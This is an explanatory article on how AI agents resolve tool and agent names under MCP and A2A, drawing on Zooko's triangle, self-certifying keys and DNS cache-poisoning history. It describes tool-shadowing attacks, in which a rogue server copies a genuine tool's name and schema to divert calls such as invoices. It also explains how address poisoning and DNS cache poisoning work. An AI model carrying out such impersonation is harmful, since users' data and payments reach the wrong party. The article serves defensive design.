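# How AI agents should resolve which tool or principal a name refers to

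## How an agent gets from a name to an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading a file, querying a database, sending a message or passing part of a job to another agent. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software makes the call. Users also rely on names. "Send this invoice", "ask payments about it" and "forward it to Maria" each contain a word that has to refer to one particular program, company or person. On an open system, the same word can easily match two of them.

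The *host* is the application that runs the model and carries out its calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A host gets many of its tools from *servers*, which are programs that other parties often write and run. A server's *provider* is the person or organisation that operates it. Much of the difficulty in resolving names arises because users trust a provider, such as an accounting firm, but the host exchanges messages only with the server.

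The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how hosts discover and call tools on servers. Its maintainers released a new revision on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host that creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. Each client talks to exactly one server, so the connections are unambiguous, but ambiguity arises when the host pools what the servers offer.

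Each server lists its tools in *tool definitions*. A definition has a name, usually a plain-language description, and an input schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool takes. The provider writes the whole definition, and the model uses it to choose a tool.

A second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), covers work that one agent hands to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the caller can see only the task's progress and the remote agent's description of itself, called an Agent Card, and not its tools, memory or model. The card has a name field, which Google Cloud's *AgentCard* defines as "a human-readable name for the agent". *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) found no stable identifier in the card and no rule in A2A that names must be unique. An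 agent therefore faces much the same naming problem when it calls another agent as when it calls a tool.

A *principal* is a person, organisation or agent that can give instructions, receive data or hold authority. The user, the accounting firm, the customer who gets the invoice and any remote agent that helps are all principals.

### Names, identifiers and bindings

A *name* is a string that a human or model reads. An *identifier* is a string that the system uses to tell things apart. A *binding* is the recorded link between a name or identifier and the one thing it stands for. A *resolver* is the component that turns a name into the thing to call or address.

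Designers of computer networks faced the same confusion decades ago. In *On the Naming and Binding of Network Destinations*, which first appeared in 1982, Saltzer (1993) proposed asking two questions about any name: in what context is it bound, and to what object? For a tool called `send_invoice` on an accounting firm's server, the context is that server, and the string works as an identifier because it leads to one function. When the tools of two servers are put into one list, that context is lost, and the same string is only a name, no longer an identifier.

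Saltzer also warned designers that a table of bindings leaves some links out. His example was a table that placed the "Lockheed DIALOG Service" on node 5 of a network. The table records which machine runs the service because people expect that to change. The link between the name and an actual service, with its management and files, is in users' programs, documentation and scribbled notes. A host's table has the same limit. It may record that `send_invoice` goes to connection 2, while only the user knows that connection 2 should be the firm they hired. The host can follow its table without error and still send the invoice to the wrong company.

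### Following one request

Suppose a small business owner connects a host to her accounting provider's server, which offers a tool called `send_invoice`. She later adds a second server, from a developer she has never heard of, for its currency converter. That server also offers a tool called `send_invoice`. She opens an invoice and types "send this invoice". She means the accounting provider's tool, but she has not said so, and she may not know that the other one exists.

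Her request depends on four separate resolutions, the earliest of which happened before she typed anything.

**The registry.** She probably found both servers in an online catalogue, or registry. Smithery had more than 7,000 servers in 2025. A registry resolves a company's name, or a need such as "currency converter", to a particular server. The obvious failure is a listing that carries the accounting provider's name but belongs to somebody else. Every later step then works correctly, but for the wrong party. Registries differ in how they check ownership. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, addresses this by storing a server's description of itself separately from what the network has verified about its publication. A less obvious failure is that she gets more than she looked for. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context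 Protocol* (2026) reports that marketplaces typically sort whole servers into coarse categories. A listing under "currency" therefore may not show that the server also includes an invoicing tool.

The host sends each server a `tools/list` request and combines the answers. Model Context Protocol's official developer guide, *Architecture overview*, calls the result a "unified tool registry". Its sample code appends each server's tools to one list and has no step for handling duplicates. Both `send_invoice` tools remain if the programmer stores them in a plain list, but in a table keyed by tool name, the later one may replace the earlier one, and the model would then never receive the accounting provider's tool.

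Hosts have better ways to handle two tools with the same name. The resolver tested in Iyer's *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) resolves every call to a pair of server and tool, so the two tools stay distinct. Other hosts combine the pair into a single string. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), for example, presented a mail tool to the model as `email-server-ab_send_email` in its experiments. A host can also refuse duplicate names. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* found that, in September 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK raised an error on duplicates, while Claude Code added unique prefixes. Refusing is safe, but it stops the owner from using two servers together even if the shared name is a coincidence. Prefixes let her use both, provided that a stranger who runs one of the servers can't influence the prefix.

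**The model's choice.** The model now gets the owner's words and the merged definitions. It does not communicate with the servers, and it usually sees no network address, certificate or contract. It picks a tool from the names, descriptions and schemas, so it decides which tool should handle "send this invoice" by reading text that the competing providers wrote. It can pick the wrong tool, sometimes often. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) reports a test in which three of five models chose the attacker's tool every time when that tool copied the real one's name and description and accepted the same arguments. A model may also ask the user which provider she means. That avoids a silent mistake, but she has to answer from whatever the host shows her.

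The model returns a tool name and arguments, and the host has to select a connection for the call. The sample code in the Model Context Protocol guide looks up the client by tool name alone. If two entries share that name, the model's output doesn't identify which one it selected, so the result depends on incidental details of the host's code, such as whether it takes the first match or the last. Even a model that correctly chose the accounting provider's tool from its description could not pass that choice to the host. Kumar reproduced this kind of failure between remote agents in six software integrations.

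The host's message to the server uses the name the server advertised, `send_invoice`. Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP also carry the tool name in a header, `Mcp-Name`, so that a gateway (an intermediary that forwards traffic) can route a call without opening the message. The header doesn't include the provider's name, so a gateway in front of several servers needs its own rule for handling tools that share a name.

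A *misbinding* occurs when a request meant for one provider reaches another. In the example, the stranger receives the customer's details and the amounts. It could also change the bank account number, forward the altered invoice and report success. It does not automatically get the owner's password for the accounting service. Kumar distinguishes diverting a message from transferring credentials or authority, and only the diversion follows directly from sending the call to the wrong place. Any further harm depends on what the host attaches to the call and what it does with the reply.

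### What the MCP specification requires

In technical standards "must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason. The difference matters a great deal here. The July 2026 rules that bear on names are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026):

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
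| Tool names on one server | Be unique | SHOULD |
| Hosts or proxies that merge several servers | Disambiguate, for example with a server identifier as prefix | SHOULD |
| The name a server reports for itself | Do not rely on it for disambiguation | SHOULD NOT |
| Self-reported server information generally | Do not rely on it for security decisions | SHOULD NOT |
| Annotations (optional notes on a tool's behaviour) | Treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |

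Every rule about names in the table is a recommendation, and the only "must" concerns annotations. A host that merges two lists and quietly keeps the last `send_invoice` goes against the advice but breaks no absolute requirement. Researchers sometimes overstate the rules. Anbiaee and colleagues write that MCP "requires" tool names to be unique within a server, but the specification uses only "should". It has no uniqueness rule across servers, and it gives the example of two servers that each expose a tool called `search`.

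The rule is mild partly because it began as a Model Context Protocol project proposal about which characters a tool name may contain and how long it may be. Under the proposal, names should be unique "within their namespace", and the entry for security implications was "None". That entry is reasonable for a rule about permitted characters, but the proposal leaves open who decides what a name refers to once a host has several namespaces. On that question, the current text offers only the advice to disambiguate.

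A tool's prefix has to come from something the host or the user controls, such as the label on the connection in the host's own settings. Servers should identify themselves in each result, in a field called `serverInfo`, but the protocol does not verify that name. According to the specification, the field is for display, logging and debugging. Microsoft suggested in 2025 that hosts generate namespaces from server names. If that means the name a server reports for itself, the method will usually separate two honest providers, but a stranger could report the accounting provider's name and get its prefix.

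### The stranger who is already inside

The security question concerns a weak attacker. In the threat model of Anbiaee and colleagues, the attacker runs a server that the host can access alongside the legitimate one, and chooses the name, description and schema of its own tools. It has not compromised the host, the model, the legitimate server or the network. In the invoice example, the owner let the attacker in when she added the currency converter.

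Encryption and ordinary login checks do not address this, because the connection to the stranger's server is secure and really does lead there. MCP's separation between servers does not help much either. It is meant to keep the stranger from reading the whole conversation or looking into the accounting server, but the stranger needs neither, because any customer of the accounting provider can list its tools and copy a definition word for word.

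For A2A, Kumar lists the conditions that must all hold for the attack to work, and they also apply well to tools. Both parties must be in the same host or shared system, the attacker must be able to set its own name, and the resolver must let the attacker win the collision. Somebody must later use the ambiguous name, and the legitimate party must be allowed to receive data or exercise authority that the attacker is not. Without that difference in trust, as with two interchangeable weather services, a mix-up does little harm beyond some loss of accuracy or availability. The model doesn't cover outsiders who haven't been admitted to the system, or whether the owner should have connected the second server in the first place.

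Many collisions involve no attacker. Microsoft's survey covered 1,470 servers from two registries and found name collisions among 775 tools. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. Programmers often choose these names. In the forum post *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a `get_file_contents` call meant for the note-taking program Obsidian went to the tool of the same name for the code-sharing site GitHub. The user noticed because GitHub's tool required an argument, the owner of the files, that Obsidian's does not need.

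An imitator would accept the same arguments as the real tool, so a misdirected call would run without an error. Its name can differ from the real tool's. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists exact duplicates under name spoofing, but also near-synonyms (`generate_support_incident` beside the genuine `create_support_ticket`), letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and descriptions with phrases such as "always use this tool first". A check for duplicate names catches only the exact copies.

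Iyer classifies namespace collision and tool shadowing, where one server's tool stands in for another's, as separate types of error. The distinction makes sense for measurement, and the remedies also differ. Almost any consistent prefix resolves an accidental collision, but stopping an imitator requires a prefix that the imitator cannot choose. However, the host seldom has any evidence of intent. A second `send_invoice` looks the same when it arrives whether its author was careless or dishonest, so a host that waits for signs of malice before separating the two tools will usually act too late.

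## Deciding what a name must guarantee: Zooko's triangle

When a host puts a prefix on a tool, it relies on a registry, the provider or its own user to say what the prefix means. The alternative is a name that proves by itself who holds it, but people cannot read such names. In 2001 the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that every kind of name involves a similar trade-off. Engineers call his argument *Zooko's triangle* because it concerns three desirable properties, and a name seems able to have only two of them.

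### The 2001 argument

Wilcox-O'Hearn had file-sharing networks in mind, in which a name leads to data on machines that belong to strangers. His essay, *Names* (2001), uses three properties:

- *Secure*: an attacker cannot force a lookup to return an incorrect value. What counts as incorrect depends on a policy about who owns which name, and that policy has to be the same for everyone.
- *Decentralised* (he wrote "distributed"): no central authority controls the names. He treated this as the same thing as names that cross trust boundaries, so that people who do not trust one another can share them.
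- *Human-meaningful* (he wrote "human-usable"): people can remember the name and use it themselves.

His reasoning starts with names he called "self-authenticating", meaning that anyone who has both the name and the thing it leads to can verify the link without help. One way to get such a name is to compute it from the thing itself with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives the same string, so anyone can repeat the calculation and trust a match. Strangers can use these names without relying on an authority, but the names look like random characters, and people can't memorise them.

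A name such as `payments` is easy to remember, but the word doesn't show what it refers to, so an agent has to ask someone. Readable names therefore seem to require either a central authority that everyone asks or a system where anyone can answer, which carries the risk of fraud by an attacker.

Wilcox-O'Hearn presented this as a doubt, writing, "I didn't prove that it is impossible". He invited readers to show him a design with all three properties, provided they first stated the policy that decides who owns a name. Much of the later argument depends on that condition.

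### Where common names fall

| Name | Secure | Decentralised | Human-meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Yes, if the authorities act properly | No | Yes |
| Key fingerprint (a hash of a public key) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nickname that a provider chooses for itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| MCP tool name on one server | Yes, if the provider acts properly | No, the provider assigns it | Yes |
| The same tool name in a merged list | No | Yes | Yes |

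The first two rows are standard. *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* (2014) classifies domain names the same way. It groups the addresses of hidden sites on the anonymity network Tor with the fingerprints, because each address is a hash of a public key. The name in an A2A Agent Card and the name an MCP server reports for itself are both nicknames.

A tool name's place in Zooko's triangle changes when the host merges its tool lists, because the provider is a small central authority on its own server but cannot control the names that strangers add. One of Wilcox-O'Hearn's headings describes this failure: "Non-Self-Authenticating Names Cannot Span Trust Boundaries". More descriptive names, such as the `tickets_search` that modelcontextprotocol.info's *Writing Effective MCP Tools* recommends over `search`, do not fix this, because an imitator can copy them too.

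### How a self-certifying identifier works

A *self-certifying identifier* is one that a provider computes from a public key, so that it can prove ownership without an authority. For the accounting provider, the procedure would be:

1. The provider generates a random private key, which it keeps secret, and computes the matching public key. The private key makes digital signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them.
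2. It hashes the public key, and the result is its identifier. An Ethereum address is a familiar example. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a 160-bit identifier that a fixed procedure derives from a private key. Written in hexadecimal, which uses sixteen symbols, it has 40 characters.
3. The business owner gets the identifier from a source she already trusts, such as her contract with the firm, and her host stores it.
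4. When a server claims the identifier, the host asks for its public key, hashes the key and compares the result with the stored string.
5. The host sends the server a fresh random number to sign, and checks the signature against the public key.

The procedure uses no registry. The fourth step ties the public key to the identifier, so a stranger who substitutes a different key fails there. The fifth makes the server prove that it holds the private key, which a stranger who copied the identifier can't do.

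The third step is the weak point. The procedure proves that today's server holds the key the owner was once given, but not that the key belonged to her accountants. If she copied the identifier from a fraudulent web page, the host will authenticate the fraudster without error.

### The cost of showing only part of a key

Because people dislike long strings, software often shows only a few characters, which removes most of the protection. Each hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so a random key has a one in 16⁸ (2³²) chance of matching eight chosen characters. An attacker therefore has to generate about 4.3 billion keys, on average, to find a match.

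How long that takes depends on the hardware. *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (2025) assumes a million keys per second in a similar calculation for Bitcoin. The table uses that speed and a speed a thousand times higher, which the attacker could reach with a thousand such machines.

| Characters matched | Average trials | At 1 million per second | At 1 billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2³² (4.3 billion) | 72 minutes | 4 seconds |
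| 10 | 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 15 | 2⁶⁰ (1.2 × 10¹⁸) | 36,500 years | 37 years |
| 40 | 2¹⁶⁰ (1.5 × 10⁴⁸) | 5 × 10³⁴ years | 5 × 10³¹ years |

Criminals do this on a large scale in *address poisoning*, which *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains. Cryptocurrency wallets abbreviate addresses, so the attacker makes an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim deals with. The attacker then sends the victim a transaction, often worth nothing, so that the false address appears in the victim's history next to the real one, and the victim may later copy the wrong one. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) counts 17.4 million attempts in which the first four and last four characters matched, which is the eight-character case.

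It also counts over 1.4 million attempts that matched seven characters at the start and eight at the end. By the table, which is calculated for an attacker targeting one particular address, a 15-character match should take decades even at the higher speed. An attacker who will accept any of a million victims needs about a millionth of the trials, which would take about 19 minutes at a billion per second. A host that displays 15 characters is therefore much less safe than the table suggests if the attacker has many possible targets.

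People often fail to notice when one address has been swapped for another. *EthClipper* (2021) describes malicious software that replaces an address when the user copies and pastes it. It estimates that five office computers could prepare lookalikes matching ten digits for half of all incoming addresses. It also cites a small study in which 30% of participants using one hardware wallet overlooked a false Bitcoin address that shared only 20% of its symbols with the real one.

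Short identifiers can be made harder to imitate. In 2007, Paul Crowley proposed that software run a slow calculation for every key, so that each of an attacker's trials also takes longer. According to an email quoted in *Squaring Zooko's triangle* (Witmond, 2013), this raises the work of finding a colliding identifier from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸⁸, a factor of about 17 million. Crowley encoded the result as a string of words that people can remember, but the holder can't choose the words, so they contain no information about who the holder is. For an agent system, it is simpler to compare the whole identifier in code and use abbreviations only for display.

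### Blockchains and the claim to all three

Several people have claimed to refute the triangle, and one design they cite is older than the triangle. In *Secure Property Titles with Owner Authority*, Szabo (1998) addressed public land records, which governments and forgers have often destroyed or falsified. He proposed that many parties keep copies of a register and agree on its contents by voting, while only the current owner can sign a title away. Szabo (1999) applied the idea to internet domain name registries in *Using crypto to solve a part of the DNS/TM mess*. The register needs no single authority, but it fails if enough voters conspire.

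In January 2011 the programmer Aaron Swartz described a version based on Bitcoin's method. Each line of a public list holds a name, a key and a number that its author has to find by trial and error, so adding a line takes computing time. Readers trust the longest list, and for any name they take the first line that contains it. Machines already in the network never replace existing lines, so a latecomer can't seize an old name. Swartz conceded that a new machine has to get its first copy of the list from somebody, who could supply a false one, so it has to know at least one honest participant beforehand.

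Hardman (2024), in *Zooko and Houdini*, describes Namecoin and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) as variations on this idea. Both let people register readable names on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* notes that a lookup is not secure at every moment, because the participants agree on one answer only eventually, and only if not too many of them cheat. No single company or court can order a majority of participants to reassign a name, so it seems too strong to regard a list that everyone must accept as a central authority run by majority vote, as some critics do.

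These systems come very close to meeting Wilcox-O'Hearn's challenge if the policy is that a name belongs to whoever registers it first. The problem is the policy, because the first person to register a company's name is often not the company.

Namecoin's fees did not prevent *squatting*, which means registering names in order to resell or block them. The early prices were meant to make squatting expensive, according to *Providing better confidentiality and authentication on the Internet using Namecoin and MinimaLT* (2014). But when Kalodner, Carlsten and colleagues examined Namecoin in *An Empirical Study of Namecoin and Lessons for Decentralized Namespace Design* (2015), they found "a system in disrepair". Of about 200,000 registered names, only 28 had non-trivial content and were not held by squatters.

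ENS had the same problem from its first months. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021) lists the ten addresses that held the most names of known brands. Together they held 2,956 such names, and the largest holder had 933. All ten began registering names between May and September 2017, and their holdings included `wiktionary.eth` and `naver.eth`, the name of a large Korean web company.

Squatting can also lead to fraud. A 2015 mailing-list post, *Namecoin, squatting and decentralized solutions to Zooko's triangle*, points out that a phisher might buy Namecoin's `d/facebook` from its squatter and earn more from fraud than from selling the name to Facebook. The blockchain would then protect the phisher's ownership of the name as firmly as anyone else's. A host that resolved "our accountants" through such a system would get a unique and unforgeable answer that could still be the wrong company.

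The guarantee doesn't cover look-alike names either. A blockchain can ensure that only one person holds `acme-accounting`, but someone else can still register `acme-acounting` because it is a different string. To refuse the second name, someone has to judge that it is too close to the first, and giving anyone that power over everyone's names brings back an authority.

### Lost keys and the power to reassign

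If a name is controlled by a private key, its owner can lose the name when the key is lost or stolen. Namecoin requires the holder to renew a name every 36,000 blocks, which took around 200 days in 2014. An owner who has lost the key can't renew, so the name lapses and anyone may take it, including someone who wants the visitors or payments meant for the previous holder. If names didn't expire, a name whose key was lost would stay out of use permanently. The software can't distinguish a thief who copies the key from the owner, whereas a conventional registrar could look at the evidence and give the name back.

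The same power allows a registrar to take a name away. In an August 2012 blog post, Tony Finch used this to object to the triangle itself. He argued that a central authority that can withdraw or reassign a name can break the link between the name and what it stood for, which is what an attacker tries to do. He concluded that a name that isn't decentralised isn't secure either, so the three properties are not independent and "choose two" is misleading. *Challenges in Decentralized Name Management*, a measurement study of ENS, gives the ease with which authorities and registrars can take down domain names as a reason why people wanted a decentralised service.

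Finch's objection holds for any host that stores a name today to use it next year, though Wilcox-O'Hearn's definition partly answers it. Wilcox-O'Hearn measured security against an ownership policy, so if the policy is that the registrar decides who owns a name, a reassigned name still leads to its proper owner. But the objection still holds for a business owner whose invoices now go to a new holder of her accountants' old name, because she meant the firm, whatever the registrar's policy.

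Finch preferred different terms, from an essay by Marc Stiegler: memorable, global and securely unique. A name can have any one of these properties without the others. "Global" means only that everyone can use the same name, regardless of who runs the system. These terms suit agent systems better because they show which property a host can do without. The owner's host has to tell two invoicing tools apart, but it doesn't need the rest of the world to use its labels. It can therefore use names that are memorable and securely unique but not global, as a *petname* system does by letting each user assign private names to keys.

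Hardman reaches a similar position by questioning what "human-friendly" means. The same woman is "Mom" in one person's address book and "Regina Q. Public" in another's, and the names don't conflict because each person consults only their own book. A name in an alphabet the reader doesn't know is hardly human-friendly. Hardman concludes that network protocols should use secure identifiers, and that people should find those identifiers through names they choose themselves.

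### When the reader is a model

If friendliness depends on the reader, a language model might be able to use the keys themselves as names. Wilcox-O'Hearn ruled them out as everyday names because people can't memorise them, but a model only has to copy a string already in its input.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copied random strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters almost flawlessly, with 50 trials at each length. The longest strings were as long as 75 Ethereum addresses, so errors in copying a single address should be rare. However, each prompt contained only one string, and an agent may have dozens of identifiers in its context.

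The same models sometimes failed badly when the string contained long runs of one letter, either stopping early or going on too long. The usual explanation is that a model copies by finding the place in the input that matches what it has just written and writing whatever came next there. A few characters are enough to identify that place in a random string, but they match many places in a repetitive one. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, using 1,000-character inputs that repeated a short block with some characters flipped at random. Accuracy fell as more of the blocks were left intact.

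Most keys contain little repetition, but a list of keys may contain more. Many identifier formats begin with a fixed prefix, and an attacker can spend 72 minutes generating a key that shares the real key's first eight characters. If both keys are in the list, a model that has just written those eight characters could continue with the rest of either one. Neither group tested this case, so the size of the risk is unknown, but it would be easy to measure, and an auditor should measure it before letting a model write raw keys.

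Long lists are harder to copy exactly than single strings. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on copying decimals of about 28 digits into program code. gpt-oss-120b copied 100 numbers perfectly in every run, but no model copied 300 perfectly in 2,200 runs. The best runs stopped well short of the end, which may partly reflect limits on output length, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, the proposed remedy takes little effort. The model plans, and ordinary software writes out and checks the exact data.

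A name's format also affects accuracy, at least for weaker models. In *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models could find the value stored under a given key. Some of the keys were UUIDs, the 32-digit hexadecimal identifiers common in databases. Replacing the hyphens in the UUIDs with ampersands reduced LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 81% to 10%. That model dates from 2023, and current ones are probably much less fragile. But in September 2025, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* still advised tool builders to avoid such strings. It reported that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with small index numbers, "significantly improves Claude's precision in retrieval tasks", but gave no figures.

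Long strings also take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. A host that attached a 40-character address to each of 300 tools would add 12,000 characters of near-random text before the user typed anything. In one of Anthropic's examples, a tool's reply shrank from 206 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) to 72 when it left out the identifiers and other details. However, the model needs some of those identifiers for its next call.

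An agent can copy an identifier exactly and still have the wrong one. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent first had to establish which charge was the duplicate. Evidence about charge C1 cannot justify a refund of C2, even if the amounts are equal. Once the agents had gathered the required evidence, they usually carried out a single action with the right target and arguments. They failed more often before that point, by acting too soon or giving up the investigation.

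A key also has to be linked to its owner. If a model is given two fingerprints and the request "send this invoice", it can copy either one perfectly but can't tell which belongs to the accountants. That link has to come from the user or from someone she trusts. Wilcox-O'Hearn suggested a program on the user's side, "loyal" to the user, that translates between keys and readable names. A model by itself is poorly suited to this, because a stranger could write a tool description claiming that the stranger's key is the accountants'. The host can instead keep the table of keys and names in ordinary code, show the model a short label, and look up the full key after the model has chosen.

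## Learning from attacks on the domain name system

A host that keeps its own table of names does the same job as the Domain Name System (DNS), which resolves names for the whole internet. Attackers have had more than thirty years to find weaknesses in the DNS, and most of what they found applies to any system that turns names into destinations.

The DNS turns a name such as `www.foo.com` into the numerical address of a computer. The user's device passes the name to a DNS resolver, which an internet provider or employer often runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for `com`. Those refer it to the servers for `foo.com`, which give the address. This chain of referrals is *delegation*, and the part of the DNS tree that one party runs is its *zone*. The resolver caches the answer and gives it to everyone who asks until the *time to live*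 (TTL) set by the answering server runs out.

### Cache poisoning and the 2008 repair

An attacker poisons a cache by getting a resolver to store a false answer. DNS questions and answers usually travel as single packets, without a connection, so the attacker can send a reply with the real server's address forged as the sender. Before 2008 the main obstacle was a 16-bit query number. The resolver puts it in the question, the real server copies it into the reply, and the resolver accepts the first reply that matches. An attacker who can't see the question has to guess the number from 65,536 possibilities.

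Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, showed how weak that obstacle was. The attacker can choose when the race starts, for instance by putting a link in a web page that makes the victim's resolver look up a name. Forged replies can then arrive before the real server has even received the question. If 100 of them, each with a different number, arrive in time, the attacker wins that race with a probability of 100/65,536, or about 1 in 655. The chance of at least one win in *n* races is

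1 − (1 − 100/65,536)ⁿ

which reaches one half at about 454 races.

When the attacker loses a race, the resolver caches the true answer and sends no more queries for that name until the TTL runs out. With a TTL of one day, 454 races would take about 15 months, so many engineers thought the attack was impractical. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for names that nobody had looked up before, such as `1.foo.com`, `2.foo.com` and `3.foo.com`. Each one starts a new race immediately. At a tenth of a second per race, 454 races take 45 seconds.

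An attacker who wins the race for `83.foo.com`, a name nobody visits, can still redirect visitors of `www.foo.com`. The forged reply can be a referral that names `www.foo.com` as the server to query and gives the attacker's address for it. The resolver stores that address and sends later visitors to it. It accepts the extra record because of the *bailiwick* rule, which lets the servers for `foo.com` supply records for any name that ends in `foo.com`, but not for other domains. Engineers introduced the rule after 1997, when Eugene Kashpureff added records declaring a new top-level domain to his replies, and resolvers accepted them.

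Nearly all DNS vendors released a repair on 8 July 2008, about three months after a private meeting at Microsoft, according to DNS-OARC's timeline. Resolvers now send each question from a randomly chosen port (a number that marks one end of a network exchange), and a forged reply has to match the port as well. The CERT Coordination Center estimated in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) that this gives an attacker about 16 more bits to guess. With 64,000 ports, an attacker who sends 100 forged replies per race needs about 29 million races for an even chance of success, instead of 454. Hubert and van Mook (2009) calculated in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* that an attacker sending 7,000 replies a second would reach even odds in 7 seconds against one port and in 116 hours against 64,000. Both times assume a domain with a single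 name server, and they would be about 2.5 times as long for the average domain, which has about 2.5 name servers.

The vendors could have chosen a stricter repair. Someone proposed changing one character of code so that a resolver would keep the name server it had on record until the TTL ran out. Kaminsky objected that a legitimate change of Google's name servers could then take 95 hours to reach users, and that no operator would install a patch that risked such an outage. A host that refuses to update a stored binding faces the same trade-off between blocking malicious changes and accepting legitimate ones promptly.

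Random ports make a guess harder but don't prove who sent the reply, so researchers have kept looking for ways an attacker could avoid guessing. In *DNS-CPM*, Afek, Berger and Bremler-Barr (2025) trace the attacks up to 2024. In many of them, the attacker learns the port indirectly, which again leaves only the 16-bit query number to guess. Others exploit the way networks split large replies into fragments. Only the first fragment carries the port and the query number, so an attacker who can predict a separate fragment number may need just one packet to replace the second half of a genuine reply.

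Newer flaws often undo an old repair:

- ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) reported that an attacker could sometimes predict both the port and the query number in BIND, a widely used DNS program that ISC maintains. The fault lay in its random number generator.
- On the same day, ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) disclosed that BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted from an answer, much as resolvers had been in 1997.
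- If a resolver has several identical questions open at once, a forged reply needs to match only one of them. Vendors closed off this "birthday attack" around 2003. NLnet Labs' *CVE-2025-5994* explains how a later feature, which sends servers information about the user's network, reopened it by making resolvers send separate questions for the same name.
- *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026) poisoned the cache on an Ubuntu computer with help from a malicious app on the same machine. The app revealed the port, and an outside machine that could send hundreds of thousands of packets a second then tried all 65,536 query numbers before the question timed out.

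An MCP host talks to each server over its own connection, so an outsider can't succeed just by replying first. The last attack is closer to the host's situation because the attacker already has a program inside. The bailiwick rule also applies well to MCP hosts. Whoever builds or audits a host should check which names each server may answer for. If a reply from the currency converter can add or overwrite an entry for the accounting provider, the host has the fault that Kashpureff exploited.

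### What DNSSEC signatures prove

ISC's *DNS Cache Poisoning Issue ("Kaminsky bug")* (2008) called DNSSEC, the DNS Security Extensions, "the only full solution". Under DNSSEC, the operator of a zone signs its records with a private key. The parent zone publishes a signed hash of the matching public key, so a resolver can check `foo.com` against `com`, and `com` against the root. The resolver needs only the root's public key in advance. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* calls this key the trust anchor.

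A valid DNSSEC signature proves that whoever holds the zone's key published the record and that nobody altered it afterwards. Signed records can also prove that a name does not exist, which stops an attacker from passing off a real name as nonexistent. DNSSEC doesn't encrypt queries or show whether the zone's owner is honest.

Operators signed the root in 2010, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts, but most domains still have no signatures. CircleID cites figures from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen showing that in 2025, 36% of users' queries went through resolvers that check signatures, while only 7% of domains had a signed zone with a secure link from the parent. A user is protected only where both conditions hold. Part of the difficulty is passing each new key to the parent zone by hand. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026)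 reports that several national domains, including `.ch`, `.cz` and `.se`, automate this successfully. Generic domains such as `.com`, which has 159.4 million domains, need approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS. In February 2026, differences between the existing national systems were delaying that approval.

The trust anchor also has to change occasionally. ICANN switched the root to a new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went ahead as planned, that ICANN was assessing reports of affected systems, and that the old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Many resolvers accept a new root key automatically after it has appeared in the root zone, signed by the old key, for a set period. A host that stores providers' keys will need a similar procedure, or every routine key change will look like an attack.

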